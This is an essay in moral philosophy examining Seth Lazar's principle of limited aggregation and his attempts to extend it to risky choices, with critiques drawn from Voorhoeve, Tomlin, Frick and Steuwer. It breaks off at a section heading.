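# Seth Lazar on limited aggregation under risk, and the imposition of small catastrophic risks

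## Claims, relevance and Lazar's principle for choices under certainty

In moral philosophy, aggregation means adding up harms or benefits that fall on different people. If one person stands to lose a great deal and many others a little each, someone who aggregates adds up the small losses and asks whether the sum is bigger than the large loss. Limited aggregation, also called partial aggregation, is the view that lesser harms to many people can sometimes, but not always, add up to outweigh a greater harm to one. In *Limited Aggregation and Risk* (2018), Seth Lazar gave a version of the view for choices whose outcomes are known, then tried to extend it to real choices, which nearly always involve risk.

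The discussion relies mainly on two cases. In Life for Headaches, a rescuer can either save one person's life or spare any number of other people a minor, passing headache each. In Life for Legs, the rescuer can either save one life or save the legs of some number of other people. Many people think the rescuer should save the life in Life for Headaches, no matter how many people would get headaches. Many of them also think that in Life for Legs, the rescuer should save the legs if enough people would otherwise lose them.

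It is hard to hold both judgements at once. If headaches have any weight and weights add, then some number of headaches outweighs a death. But someone who refuses to add at all must let any number of people lose their legs to save one life. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, considers a billion people facing paralysis against one facing death, and finds the refusal to add the least plausible of the available positions. Some evidence suggests that many people hold both judgements. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. About 64% would let enough cases of paraplegia outweigh one death but would never let headaches do so, 31% would let neither outweigh a death, and 4% would let both. Voorhoeve concedes that people who already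 cared about the puzzle were probably more likely to answer.

### When a lesser harm is relevant

The usual explanation of the two judgements goes back to T. M. Scanlon and Frances Kamm. On this view, losing one's legs is close enough in seriousness to dying to be "relevant" to it, but a headache is not. Relevant harms may be added up and weighed against the greater harm, while irrelevant ones are ignored. This names the line between legs and headaches, but we still need an account of where the line falls and why.

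In *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014), Alex Voorhoeve proposes a principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help, which is stronger the more the person would gain and the worse off she would otherwise be. A claim is relevant if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim competing with it. The rescuer should satisfy the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

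Voorhoeve decides what is "strong enough" by taking the perspective of the person with the weaker claim, who is morally permitted to favour themselves to some extent. Suppose someone is about to become paraplegic, a stranger is about to die, and the first person has the resources to cure only one of them. Saving the stranger would be admirable but not required, so a claim against paraplegia is relevant to a claim against death. But nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache. A headache claim is therefore irrelevant, even if a million people have one, because each of them would have to give way to the stranger.

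Lazar adopts this idea as the "duties of rescue test". On this test, a lesser interest does not count against a greater one if the person with the lesser interest would have a duty to forgo saving herself so that someone could serve the greater one. Forgoing a benefit in this way is different from inflicting an equal harm on oneself. If she would have had to stand aside, she can hardly complain when the rescuer passes her over. The test is attractive because people can judge what one person owes another without first deciding whether headaches add up. It still relies on imprecise intuitions, and people will disagree about a lost finger or a broken wrist. Lazar suspects that duties of rescue explain why some interests are irrelevant, but he officially treats the test as a guide, so that people with other explanations can accept the principle too.

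### Maximise Satisfaction of Claims

Lazar's principle for choices under certainty is "Maximise Satisfaction of Claims", or MSC. It depends on a distinction between interests and claims. An interest is what a person stands to gain or lose in well-being between two options. A claim is an interest with special moral protection: to leave it unserved wrongs the person to some degree, even when doing so is justified overall. (Voorhoeve gives everyone a claim and calls some claims irrelevant. Lazar calls those unprotected ones mere interests.)

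An interest is sufficiently outweighed when competing interests exceed it by so much that the person would have to forgo saving herself for their sake. This is a much higher bar than being outweighed. A stranger's life is worth more than my legs, but not by enough that I must give up my legs for it. A relevant interest is one that is not sufficiently outweighed by the interest it competes with. With these terms in hand, MSC has six clauses:

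1. The weight of a person's interest is the difference between her well-being under one option and under the other, with adjustments for matters such as how badly off she is or whether she is responsible for her plight.
2. A person's interest is a claim if and only if the relevant interests competing with it do not sufficiently outweigh it.
3. A competing interest is relevant to hers if and only if hers does not sufficiently outweigh it.
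4. A claim has the same weight as the interest it protects.
5. The rescuer should satisfy the claims with the greatest total weight.
6. If the options tie on claims, perhaps because nobody has one, the rescuer may choose whichever does most for total well-being, weighted as in the first clause.

Because of the order of the last two clauses, mere interests, however many, can never outweigh a single claim. They count only when claims do not settle the choice.

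In Life for Headaches, Lazar calls the dying person Xavier and one of the headache sufferers Yolanda. Xavier's interest in living sufficiently outweighs Yolanda's interest in avoiding a headache, so hers is not relevant to his. The same is true of everyone else with a headache. Since no competing interest is relevant to his, Xavier has a claim. Yolanda has no claim, because his interest is relevant to hers and sufficiently outweighs it. Xavier's is the only claim, so the rescuer must save him.

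In Life for Legs, Yolanda would not have to give up her legs to save Xavier, so she has a claim, and so does everyone else who might lose their legs. What happens to Xavier depends on how many of them there are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a life weighs 100 and a pair of legs 30, and that an interest is sufficiently outweighed once the opposing interests weigh at least ten times as much. Against three people or fewer, the rescuer should save Xavier. Against four, the legs weigh 120 and the rescuer should save them, but Xavier still has a claim and is wronged, though justifiably. Once there are 34 people, the legs weigh 1,020. Xavier would then have to let the others be saved if the choice were his, so he no longer has a claim. Lazar does not insist that such a point exists. A reader who thinks nobody ever has to die for other people's legs can say that Xavier always keeps his claim,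 even when it is outweighed.

Lazar disagrees with Voorhoeve and Scanlon, who accept an individualist restriction: the strength or relevance of a person's claim depends on comparing that person with other individuals one at a time, never with their sum. Lazar traces the restriction to contractualism, the theory that a principle must be justifiable to each person taken singly, and does not share that commitment. On Lazar's view, duties of rescue can depend on the combined interests of several people. I may have to forgo saving both my legs if enough other people would each lose one leg otherwise, even though each of them has less at stake than I do. If a sum of relevant interests can create a duty to stand aside, it can also remove a claim. But adding irrelevant interests together cannot make them relevant, so I never have to die to prevent headaches, however many there are.

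When there is only one person on one side, dropping the restriction changes who suffers a wrong but not whom the rescuer should save. With several people on both sides, it can change the verdict, and not obviously for the better. On the invented weights, five people's legs outweigh one life, 150 to 100, since everyone involved has a claim. If both sides are multiplied by four, each of the twenty people who might lose their legs has 30 at stake against 400 and so has no claim, while each of the four dying people has 100 at stake against 600 and keeps one. The rescuer should now save the four lives, even though the ratio of legs to lives is unchanged. This happens because the second clause of MSC weighs a person's interest against those of everyone on the other side but leaves out the others on her own side. Lazar doesn't specify a factor of ten, and a subtler reading of "sufficiently" might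 soften the result, but anyone drawn to the individualist restriction has a fair point here.

### Options that nobody will choose

Critics of limited aggregation have long raised cases with more than two options. Suppose a rescuer can help only one of four groups, Life, Legs, Fingers or Headaches. Life contains one person, and each later group is larger than the one before. Each harm is relevant to its neighbour but not to the harm two steps away. On standard versions of limited aggregation, the presence of Life makes the finger claims irrelevant, and the rescuer should help Legs. If Life is not an option, the finger claims count again, and with enough fingers at stake the rescuer should help Fingers. The choice between Legs and Fingers therefore depends on whether Life is available, even though the rescuer would not help Life in either case. John Halstead added that someone who holds the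 view but does not know whether Life can be helped should pay to find out, while knowing in advance that the answer will not lead them to help Life.

Voorhoeve replies that ordinary morality has the same structure. Suppose I have a spare room and have permissibly decided not to take in an asylum seeker, because I would rather live alone. Then an old friend, to whom I once promised the room, asks to stay. I may not break the promise just to keep my privacy. But I may take in the asylum seeker instead, because if I must have a lodger, I would rather do the greater good. The friend's request has changed what I should do, even though the friend never gets the room. So if I only half remember the request, I should check whether it was made. Similarly, respect for the dying person rules out saving fingers rather than a life, but does not rule out saving legs.

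Lazar has a more direct answer for this case. Life sufficiently outweighs a single finger, and the legs at stake together outweigh Life. So, Lazar argues, the legs together must sufficiently outweigh a single finger. The members of Fingers therefore have no claims whether Life is present or not, and the rescuer should help Legs either way. Lazar could not give this answer if he had kept the individualist restriction, which is the best reason for dropping it.

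It does not cover every case, as Lazar acknowledges. Suppose that Life is absent and the numbers are different. Legs has too few people to deprive the members of Fingers of their claims, Fingers has enough people to sufficiently outweigh any one person's leg, and Headaches has so many that they outweigh Fingers. Nobody then has a claim, so the sixth clause applies and the rescuer should maximize total well-being by averting the headaches. If Fingers is removed, the members of Legs have claims again, because no number of headaches can deprive a person of the claim to keep a leg, and the rescuer should save them. The presence of Fingers therefore reverses the order of Legs and Headaches, even though Fingers gets no help in either case.

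Lazar questions whether this is so odd. When Fingers is present, each person in Legs would have a duty to stand aside for all those fingers, and granting that person a claim anyway would disregard the people in Fingers. A rescuer's choices express respect or disrespect even towards people the rescuer does not help.

I do not think this is enough. It explains why the members of Legs cannot press claims against Fingers, but not why they should lose their legs so that people with headaches can be helped, which is the kind of trade that limited aggregation was meant to forbid. Halstead's complaint also applies again, because it would be worth paying to learn whether Fingers can be helped, even though the rescuer will never help them.

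A related worry is that the view can rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Lazar compares this to a case where three people in a ring have each wrongfully poisoned the next, and they have one dose of antidote among them. If each considered only the duty to save their own victim, they would pass the bottle round until all three were dead. They should instead treat their duties as tied and draw lots. Likewise, if claims produce a circle, the options tie and the sixth clause decides. But the sixth clause is ordinary aggregation, so the protection against headaches lapses wherever there is a circle.

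### A life against quadriplegia and many headaches

Patrick Tomlin's objection needs only two options, but mixes different harms on the same side. He starts with one dying person against ten people facing severe impairment, where the ten win narrowly. Then one person facing mild impairment joins the dying person, and a billion people facing mild impairment join the ten. Mild impairment is relevant to severe impairment but not to death. On one natural reading of Voorhoeve's principle, the single newcomer counts, because that person competes only with severe impairments, and the billion do not, because they compete with a death. The additions can therefore make the ten lose, even though a billion people joined their side and only one joined the other.

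Lazar discusses a simpler form, in which the rescuer can either save Xavier's life or spare Yolanda quadriplegia and a great many others a headache. Quadriplegia is nearly as bad as death, so sparing enough people a headache as well should surely justify the second option. Under MSC as written, it cannot, because a headache is irrelevant to a life.

One could accept that result, but Lazar prefers to go back to duties of rescue. Suppose I can save a million lives by giving up my own, or 999,999 by giving up my hand. Perhaps I would have to die if that were the only way to save the million, but I do not have to die to save one more. On Lazar's account, the headache sufferers are in a similar position. Sparing them also spares Yolanda, so by giving way they would only prevent a death instead of a case of quadriplegia. They need not put up with a headache for that difference, so they have claims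 after all.

This is ingenious, and the same reasoning would seem to rescue Tomlin's billion, whose side was already ahead before they arrived. But the death and the quadriplegia fall on different people, and it does not help Xavier that someone else can walk. Lazar grants that this may matter but leaves it for another occasion, and also grants that building the reply into MSC might require restating the principle and arguing explicitly that duties of rescue make interests relevant. The repair is promising, but the six clauses do not yet contain it. Tomlin found the standard replies about unchosen options convincing and gave up the relevance view because of the mixed cases.

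Limited aggregation has survived the later debate, though its defenders have had to accept some odd results. Joe Horton argued in 2018 that every such view must either let a winning group lose after gaining more than its rival, or let two winning groups lose once they are merged. Hart (2024) replies in *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* that a careful version can avoid the first result and that the second is acceptable, much as a football team can be weaker in every position and still win. On cycles, Mann (2022) argues in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices* that Voorhoeve's own extension to three or more options fails, and offers a replacement.

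## Four tests for choices under risk, and three principles that fail them

MSC applies only when the rescuer knows the outcome of each option, and people almost never know this. Driving to work, for example, carries some chance of killing a pedestrian. If a small benefit can never justify a death, it is unclear how it can justify a chance of one. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argued that the real alternatives to aggregation work only in a few odd cases, and that extending them to ordinary risky conduct would rule out all action.

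### What a principle for risk should do

Lazar turns complaints like Fried's into four tests for any extension of limited aggregation to risk. The tests rely on expected deaths, which is the number of people at risk multiplied by each person's probability of death.

1. When the harms are relevant to each other, small risks to many people can outweigh a large risk to one. Suppose a rescuer can spare Xavier a 1/2 risk of death or spare each member of a crowd a 1/10,000,000 risk of death. Once the crowd has more than five million members, it faces more expected deaths than Xavier does, and the rescuer should help the crowd.
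2. When the harms are not relevant to each other, and one person runs a high enough risk of the greater harm, no number of lesser harms can outweigh that risk. A 9/10 risk of death should beat any number of headaches. Otherwise limited aggregation would apply only to certain death, which rescuers hardly ever face.
3. When the risk of the greater harm is low enough, lesser harms can outweigh it. Someone who takes paracetamol for a headache and then drives has a tiny chance of suffering a rare side effect, losing control of the car and hurting a bystander. They may take the pill anyway, just as they may drive to the shop for popcorn and chocolate.
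4. It can be permissible to begin a long series of such choices, even though someone will probably die before it ends. Highway authorities plant trees because they look nice, and sooner or later a driver will die by hitting one.

Some supporters of limited aggregation want a stronger version of the test about high risks. They think headaches should never count when someone is likely to die, even if each person's risk is tiny. This is hard to combine with the test about long series, since enough trips for popcorn will almost certainly kill someone. Lazar leaves the stronger version out, partly because it is more contestable and partly because he aims to answer critics who find a ban on popcorn trips absurd.

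### Maximising expected value

The obvious first approach borrows from orthodox decision theory. The rescuer assigns each option a value in each possible state of the world, multiplies each value by the probability of that state, adds up the products for each option and picks the option with the highest total. To preserve the priority of claims, Lazar sets the value of mere interests at zero in any state where someone has a claim.

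Suppose the rescuer can treat Xavier, who has a 99/100 risk of death, or a billion other people, who have a 1/10 risk of a headache. Saving Xavier's life is worth 1,000,000. Curing a headache is worth 1 if Xavier is well, and nothing if he is ill, because then only he has a claim. Treating people who aren't ill is worth nothing.

| | Xavier ill, others ill | Xavier ill, others well | Xavier well, others ill | Xavier well, others well | Expected value |
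|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.099 | 0.891 | 0.001 | 0.009 | |
| Treat Xavier | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 990,000 |
| Treat the others | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

The rescuer is therefore supposed to treat the headaches, even though Xavier will almost certainly die without treatment and the headaches probably don't exist. (Lazar's manuscript prints 999,000 where the product is 990,000. The error doesn't change the verdict, but anyone quoting the figure should check the published article.) If Xavier's risk of death is higher, the verdict is the same as long as enough people might have a headache. At a risk of 9,999 in 10,000, about 100 billion people would be enough.

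Within each state, the headaches count for nothing against Xavier's claim, but averaging across states lets headaches in the one state where Xavier is well count against his life in the others. Lazar considers this decisive against simply combining MSC with expected value. He leaves open that a more unusual decision theory might do better, perhaps one that bounds values or ranks some considerations strictly above others. In *Axiological absolutism and risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) returned to the problem for any view on which no number of lesser considerations can outweigh a greater one.

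### Ex ante MSC

The alternative is to build risk into interests and claims from the start. There are two ways to measure what a person has at stake. An ex ante interest is the difference an option makes to a person's expected well-being, judged before anyone knows the outcome. If Xavier will live for certain under one option and has a 1/2 chance of dying under the other, his ex ante interest is half the difference between life and death. An ex post interest is what a person stands to gain or lose in one particular outcome. In the outcome where Xavier dies, his ex post interest is the full difference between life and death, however unlikely his death was. If the option that was certain to save him had instead carried a 1/4 chance of death, his ex post interest would be three quarters of that difference.

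Ex ante MSC, which applies MSC only to ex ante interests, fails the test about relevant harms. In one case, a rescuer can spare either Xavier a 1/2 risk of death or each member of a crowd a 1/10,000,000 risk. Under ex ante MSC, each member of the crowd would have to accept their small risk to spare Xavier his much larger one, so only Xavier has a claim, and the rescuer should help him however big the crowd is. If the crowd has a billion members, the rescuer allows 100 expected deaths to prevent half an expected death.

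That looks fatal, but a number of philosophers think prospects are the right thing to look at. They defend ex ante contractualism, the view that a risky act must be justifiable to each person in light of that person's own prospects beforehand. The best-known version comes from Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's main example before criticising the view. A virus will kill a million children unless the government gives them one of three vaccines:

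- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of a full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death, with the risks independent of one another.
- Vaccine 3 cures 999,000 children and is certain to fail for 1,000 others, whose names the government knows.

Frick prefers Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1, and Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3, even though the government should expect about 1,000 deaths from either Vaccine 2 or Vaccine 3. The argument for Vaccine 2 over Vaccine 1 starts with one child, Ann. If full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0, then Vaccine 1 gives her 8 and Vaccine 2 gives her an expected 9.99, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2. The same is true for each of the million children. Their interests never compete, so it is hard to see at what point adding another child could make the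 choice wrong. The government can also tell the parents of any child who dies that it did what was best for that child, given everything it knew. If it instead considered only the worst-off person in the outcome, it would have to choose Vaccine 1, which leaves all million children with a paralysed leg.

Rüger, who rejects the view, calls this argument "very seductive", and it is a good argument for looking at prospects when the same option gives everyone the best prospects. But Xavier and the crowd have opposed interests, so it does not show that the rescuer should help Xavier. Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, makes a similar distinction, using the ex ante model for cases without conflicting claims and a different model for others. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, found that ex ante contractualism fits many of our intuitions about saving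 the greater number or those most at risk, but perhaps cannot fit all.

For cases of conflict, ex ante contractualists need an argument about whom we have to justify ourselves to. Rahul Kumar, whom Zameska (2025) quotes in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, grounds contractualism in a relationship of mutual recognition between persons. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, works out what this could mean for risk. Suppose the government can avert a disaster in one of two ways. In the first, Bob Johnson, a resident of Florida, will lose his leg. In the second, forty million Californians will be put under a giant roulette wheel that picks one at random to die. Before the wheel spins, no particular Californian is going to die, and each faces a risk of one in forty million. None of them could demand that Bob lose a leg to remove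 such a small risk. Steuwer asks to whom the government has failed to justify itself if it spares Bob.

Steuwer's answer changes if the victim is already settled, say by a genetic condition that nobody can trace. Then one Californian is doomed, and Bob should lose the leg. Steuwer departs from Frick here, which helps with Rüger's best counterexample. A villain holds 26 hostages in separate opaque boxes, one weak and 25 strong, and nobody knows who is in which box. The villain will either shoot at the weak box, killing the person inside, or fire at the strong boxes, which will crack and disfigure the other 25. If a disfigured life is worth 9.5 out of 10, each hostage's expected value is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 otherwise. On Frick's view, we should therefore let one person die to spare 25 people a fairly minor harm, but not if the boxes are transparent. On Steuwer's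 version, the person in the weak box faces certain death whether or not anyone can see in. Steuwer accepts that the ethics of a vaccine may then depend on whether it kills through a random mutation or an undetected gene.

Neither version avoids the problem of numbers. Frick recognizes this in a case where one miner, Jones, is trapped and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners, saving two expected lives. Frick would rescue Jones. But with 1,000 other miners, rescuing Jones would mean twenty more expected deaths, and Frick agrees that if the number of other miners is large enough, Jones must be left to die. Rüger reports that Frick gets this result by adding a second kind of moral reason, concern for people's well-being in general, which can override what contractualism requires.

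Lazar, following Joe Horton, calls this a dead end. If total well-being can override fairness to individuals, then preventing enough headaches will outweigh saving a life, which is the conclusion limited aggregation was meant to avoid. MSC also appeals to total well-being, but only when claims are tied, so headaches never compete with a claim. A pluralist could reply that only deaths and other grave harms count towards the overriding reason. But that limits aggregation a second time, by outcomes instead of prospects, and we would need a principle for doing it. Rüger adds that a theory loses much of its value if its defenders can appeal to another whenever it gives the wrong answer.

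Steuwer instead accepts the verdict. If the roulette wheel killed ten Californians instead of one, each would face a risk of one in four million, and most people would want Bob to lose the leg. Most people would also allow a vaccine that spares all forty million a two-month limp and kills ten of them at random. And they would save Bob's leg rather than prevent any number of two-month limps. So they treat the limps as worse than ten random deaths, the ten deaths as worse than the loss of the leg, and the loss of the leg as worse than the limps. They have to give up one of these judgements, and Steuwer gives up the judgement that Bob should lose his leg. Each Californian would have to call an ambulance for Bob even if there were a one in four million chance of it skidding and killing them, so none of them can complain when the government runs that risk on their behalf.

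Steuwer compares the result to other cases where morality forbids bringing about the best outcome, such as when doing so would mean using someone as a mere means. Many people who believe in such constraints allow exceptions to avert a catastrophe, and Steuwer allows one here once there are enough statistical victims (people who will die but cannot yet be identified). Lazar's rejoinder to Frick does not apply to this exception, because headaches do not add up to a catastrophe of that kind. The comparison with constraints is weaker, because constraints usually forbid harming one person to help others, whereas Lazar's rescuer harms nobody and only has to decide whom to help. Steuwer also does not specify how many statistical victims are enough. The circle of judgements is harder to answer, since anyone who wants to save the ten Californians still has to give up one of the other two judgements.

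### Ex post MSC

Ex post MSC starts from what people would actually suffer. Suppose Xavier has a 1/100,000 chance of dying without help, and the rescuer can instead spare each person in a crowd a 9/10 chance of a headache. In any outcome where Xavier dies, the others have avoided only a headache, so their interests are irrelevant to his and he has a claim. In an outcome where Yolanda, one of the crowd, gets a headache, Lazar weighs it against Xavier's death discounted by its probability. Nobody has to suffer a headache to prevent 1/100,000 of an expected death, so Yolanda has a claim too, as does everyone else in the crowd. The rescuer then discounts each claim by the probability of its outcome and adds up the results. If the crowd is large enough, the total favors sparing them the headaches.

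This principle gives the right result for popcorn trips. It also gives high risks enough weight. If Xavier's chance of dying is 9/10, anyone would have to put up with a headache to prevent it, so the crowd has no claims. And it adds up small risks of death correctly. A hundred people who each face a 1/10 risk count the same as a thousand who each face a 1/100 risk, because ten deaths are expected either way.

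A contractualist who looks at outcomes may not be able to count this way. Zameska imagines someone who must either fire a revolver at a person, with one of its six chambers loaded, or destroy a box that has a one in six chance of containing a person. The expected loss is the same. But Zameska argues that contractualists owe justification only to actual people, so they should destroy the box, because the person in front of the gun certainly exists. Lazar does not start from contractualism, so he can treat the two options alike.

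This principle permits each round taken alone but can forbid a series of them. Suppose the rescuer must decide once whether to allow 100,000 rounds of the choice between Xavier and the crowd, each with a new Xavier and a new crowd. The Xaviers now face one expected death between them. Everyone in the crowds would have to bear a headache to prevent one expected death, so their claims no longer count against the Xaviers', and the rescuer must forbid the series. On this principle, governments could not pay to treat minor ailments if the money could save a single life, and they would have to ban some construction and air travel. Lazar could avoid this by restoring the individualist restriction, so that each headache was compared only with one Xavier's tiny risk. But then enough headaches would outweigh any number of expected deaths, provided the risk was spread over enough people.

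One reply is that the benefits of roads and flights are not trivial. Lazar thinks a better reply would distinguish single acts from series. Perhaps a series is permissible when each act in it is permissible alone, while a single act that carried the same overall risk of death for the same small benefits would be wrong. Victor Tadros notes, in an abstract for a workshop at the LSE, that in other cases two acts can each be permissible while doing both is wrong, and the other way round. Lazar thinks a full theory along these lines is unlikely to succeed, but recommends it to anyone who thinks outcomes are what matter.

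The distinction between acts and series would be most useful to individual drivers and least useful to governments, which often settle millions of small risks with one decision. In an example from Steuwer, every Californian will lose a little finger to polluted groundwater unless the water is cleaned with a chemical that carries an independent one in forty million risk of death for each person who drinks it. In a county of 450,000 people, the chance that anyone dies is just over 1%, so a view based on outcomes may permit the county to use the chemical. If every county is that small, each may do so. But if the state decides for all of them, someone will quite probably die, and the same view forbids it. Every resident gets the same water and the same risk either way, so a defender of the distinction would have to explain why it matters so much whether the counties or the state makes the decision.

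### Steuwer's dilemma

In a second paper, *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues* (2021), Steuwer argues that views based on ex post claims face problems even in single choices. Their defenders must decide whether a claim in one possible state of the world can make a claim in another state irrelevant, and either answer leads to bad results.

Suppose first that it cannot. In Uncertain Rescue, a miner called Anne is trapped underground. Rescuers heard her moving seconds ago and can certainly reach her, but there is a very small chance that she will be dead when they do. They could instead spend the money on curing a great many sore throats. The sore throats are irrelevant if Anne is alive, but if she is dead, only the people with sore throats have claims. Those claims are tiny once discounted by the chance that she is dead, but enough of them together outweigh Anne's claim, so the rescuers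 should leave her. With the weights from Lazar's table and a 1% chance that she is dead, this takes just over 99 million sore throats. Some such chance exists in every real rescue, so limited aggregation would never apply, which is the same fault that ruled out the expected-value principle.

Steuwer presents the view under attack as a simplified form of ex post MSC. Lazar's full version seems to give the same result, because his method for measuring ex post interests holds fixed any fact, such as Anne's already being dead, that would also have affected what happened under the other option. Lazar's examples leave out such facts for simplicity, which is why ex post MSC appeared to respect high risks.

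If claims in one state can make claims in another irrelevant without first being discounted for their probability, even the smallest chance of finding Anne alive would take priority over relieving any number of people of chronic pain. So it is better to discount each claim by its probability and then compare it with the strongest discounted claim. But this principle has a problem with Anonymous Rescue, in which a ship with 10,000 people on board is sinking. At most one of them is still alive, nobody knows who, and there is a 50% chance that they are all dead. Each person therefore has 1/20,000 of a claim to life, which is too weak to make small benefits to other people irrelevant. If enough of those benefits are at stake, the principle implies that the rescuers should not go to the ship. Yet if they knew that the possible survivor was Anne, her claim would keep half its strength, and the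 principle implies that they should go.

The natural reply is that it doesn't matter who the survivor is, so the rescuers should treat all 10,000 possibilities as one state in which someone is alive. Steuwer objects that this assumes what people who look at outcomes are supposed to prove. The reply also fails if each passenger faces a different harm, from losing a limb to dying, because those states differ morally. The rescuers should then go if every passenger might lose a limb, but perhaps not if some might suffer something worse.

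Lazar has a better reply to Anonymous Rescue because he drops the individualist restriction. The rescuers can add up the passengers' discounted interests, which total half an expected death, before asking whether anyone should forgo a small benefit for their sake. If Lazar also stopped holding facts fixed, Anne's life would count at nearly full weight against every sore throat, and the rescuers should go down the mine. But the same adding up makes ex post MSC forbid long series of small risks, because everyone loses their claim to a trivial benefit once enough expected deaths have accumulated on the other side.

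## Lazar's hybrid principle and the objections to it

To avoid the failures of ex ante and ex post MSC, Lazar returns to duties of rescue and asks how much risk a person must bear to prevent harm to others. Suppose terrorists have planted one bomb in a subway station and another in an airport lounge. More people pass through the subway, so the bomb there exposes more people to a smaller risk each, but either bomb will kill 100 people on average. If someone could stop one of the bombs at some risk to herself, her duty would hardly depend on which bomb it was, because she would prevent 100 expected deaths either way.

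Lazar weighs a person's ex ante interest against the sum of the relevant ex post interests that compete with it. Her ex ante interest concerns the risk she would run, while the competing ex post interests concern the deaths themselves, discounted for probability. The usual limit on relevance still applies, because nobody has to accept a 9/10 risk of death to spare other people any number of headaches.

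Under the first version, Hybrid MSC I, only ex ante interests can be claims. A person's ex ante interest is a claim unless the competing sum sufficiently outweighs it, and the rescuer should satisfy the claims with the greatest total weight. This goes wrong when both sides face death. Suppose a person would have to bear a 1/2 risk of death to prevent 100 expected deaths, but not to prevent fewer. Xavier faces a 1/2 risk of death, and each of 990 million other people faces a risk of 1/10,000,000, which makes 99 expected deaths. Xavier has a claim, but the others do not, because each would have to accept their small risk to spare Xavier a much larger one. The rescuer must therefore help Xavier, which prevents half an expected death instead of 99. Lazar thinks some non-consequentialists could accept this result, but he looks for a better principle.

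### Hybrid MSC II

Lazar's preferred principle covers choices between two options, each of which puts a different group at risk. In plain terms, it has seven steps:

1. For each person, work out her ex ante interest.
2. For each person on the other side, work out the ex post interest in each outcome that goes badly for them.
3. Set aside any ex post interest that the first person's ex ante interest sufficiently outweighs. The rest are relevant.
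4. Discount each relevant ex post interest by the probability of its outcome, and add up the results. If the total sufficiently outweighs the first person's ex ante interest, she has no claim. Otherwise she has one.
5. Group together the claims that one option can serve together, and repeat the comparison for the whole set. Set aside the ex post interests that the set sufficiently outweighs, then discount and add up the rest. If the total outweighs the set, even slightly, the set is defeated.
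6. Serve the undefeated claims with the greatest total weight.
7. If there are no undefeated claims, or the options tie, the rescuer may choose whichever option does most for total expected well-being.

The important addition is the fifth step, under which a claim gives way as soon as the other side outweighs it at all, provided the interests on that side are relevant. Under Hybrid MSC I, the other side had to outweigh the claim by a great deal.

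Suppose first that Xavier faces a 9/10 risk of death and each member of a crowd faces a 9/10 risk of a headache. Anyone would be required to suffer a headache to spare Xavier that risk, so the headaches are irrelevant, and Xavier has a claim to be helped while nobody in the crowd does. The rescuer must help Xavier, however large the crowd is.

If Xavier's risk is only 1/10,000, nobody has to suffer a headache to remove it, so the headaches are relevant. Lazar thinks a person would have to accept a 1/10,000 risk of death to prevent nine million expected headaches. So if the crowd has ten million members, Xavier has no claim, and the rescuer should help the members of the crowd, who do have claims.

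Suppose the rescuer decides once for 9,000 rounds of this choice, each with a new Xavier and a new crowd. Together, the Xaviers face 9/10 of an expected death. Anyone would have to put up with a headache to prevent that, so the people in the crowds lose their claims. But the Xaviers have no claims either, since each still faces only a 1/10,000 risk and there are now far more headaches on the other side. The rescuer may therefore do what is best overall, which is to prevent 81 billion expected headaches, whereas ex post MSC would have forbidden the series.

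Finally, suppose Xavier faces a 1/2 risk of death and each of ten million people faces a 1/1,000,000 risk. Nobody has to bear a 1/2 risk of death to prevent ten expected deaths, so Xavier has a claim, while the others have none. But ten expected deaths are relevant and outweigh half an expected death, so they defeat Xavier's claim, and the rescuer should help the ten million. Here Lazar departs from MSC, under which mere interests could never outweigh a claim. Lazar adds that anyone who thinks concentrated risks matter more can give them extra weight in the first two steps, though Lazar would use the difference only to break ties.

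The principle protects people at high risk absolutely and people at low risk hardly at all, and the change between the two is abrupt. In Lazar's table, a life weighed as much as a million headaches. Suppose, to invent a figure, that competing interests sufficiently outweigh an interest once they weigh a thousand times as much. (A factor of ten would not fit Lazar's judgements, because he thinks nobody has to suffer one headache to remove a 1/10,000 risk of death, which weighs as much as 100 headaches.) If Xavier's risk of death is 1/1,000, no number of headaches can outweigh it. If it is slightly lower, a thousand can. Every version of limited aggregation draws a line, but under certainty the line can fall in the wide gap between headaches and deaths. There are no gaps between probabilities, so here the line must separate two risks that are almost the same.

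### Why only prospects can be claims

If ex post interests could also be claims, the ban on long series would return. Lazar needs a better reason than that for excluding them, and he concedes that the principle "stands in need of more argument" on this point.

Lazar argues that claims concern how people treat one another. Whether a rescuer treats someone with respect depends partly on what the rescuer knew or should have known, and so do duties of rescue. Lazar could probably prevent a murder with almost no effort by phoning the right person in Brazil, but does not know where in Brazil a murder is taking place and so breaches no duty by not calling. Similarly, if a rescuer justifiably allows a tiny risk and someone dies of it, the victim has suffered a terrible loss but has no remaining complaint against the rescuer.

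The murder example supports less than Lazar needs, because he does not know how to prevent the murder. A rescuer who knows that one person in a billion will die, and who can prevent the death by choosing the other option, does not know only who the victim is. The example of the two bombs supports the same objection, because the duty to stop a bomb does not depend on whether anyone can say who will be standing next to it.

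### One certain death among a billion people

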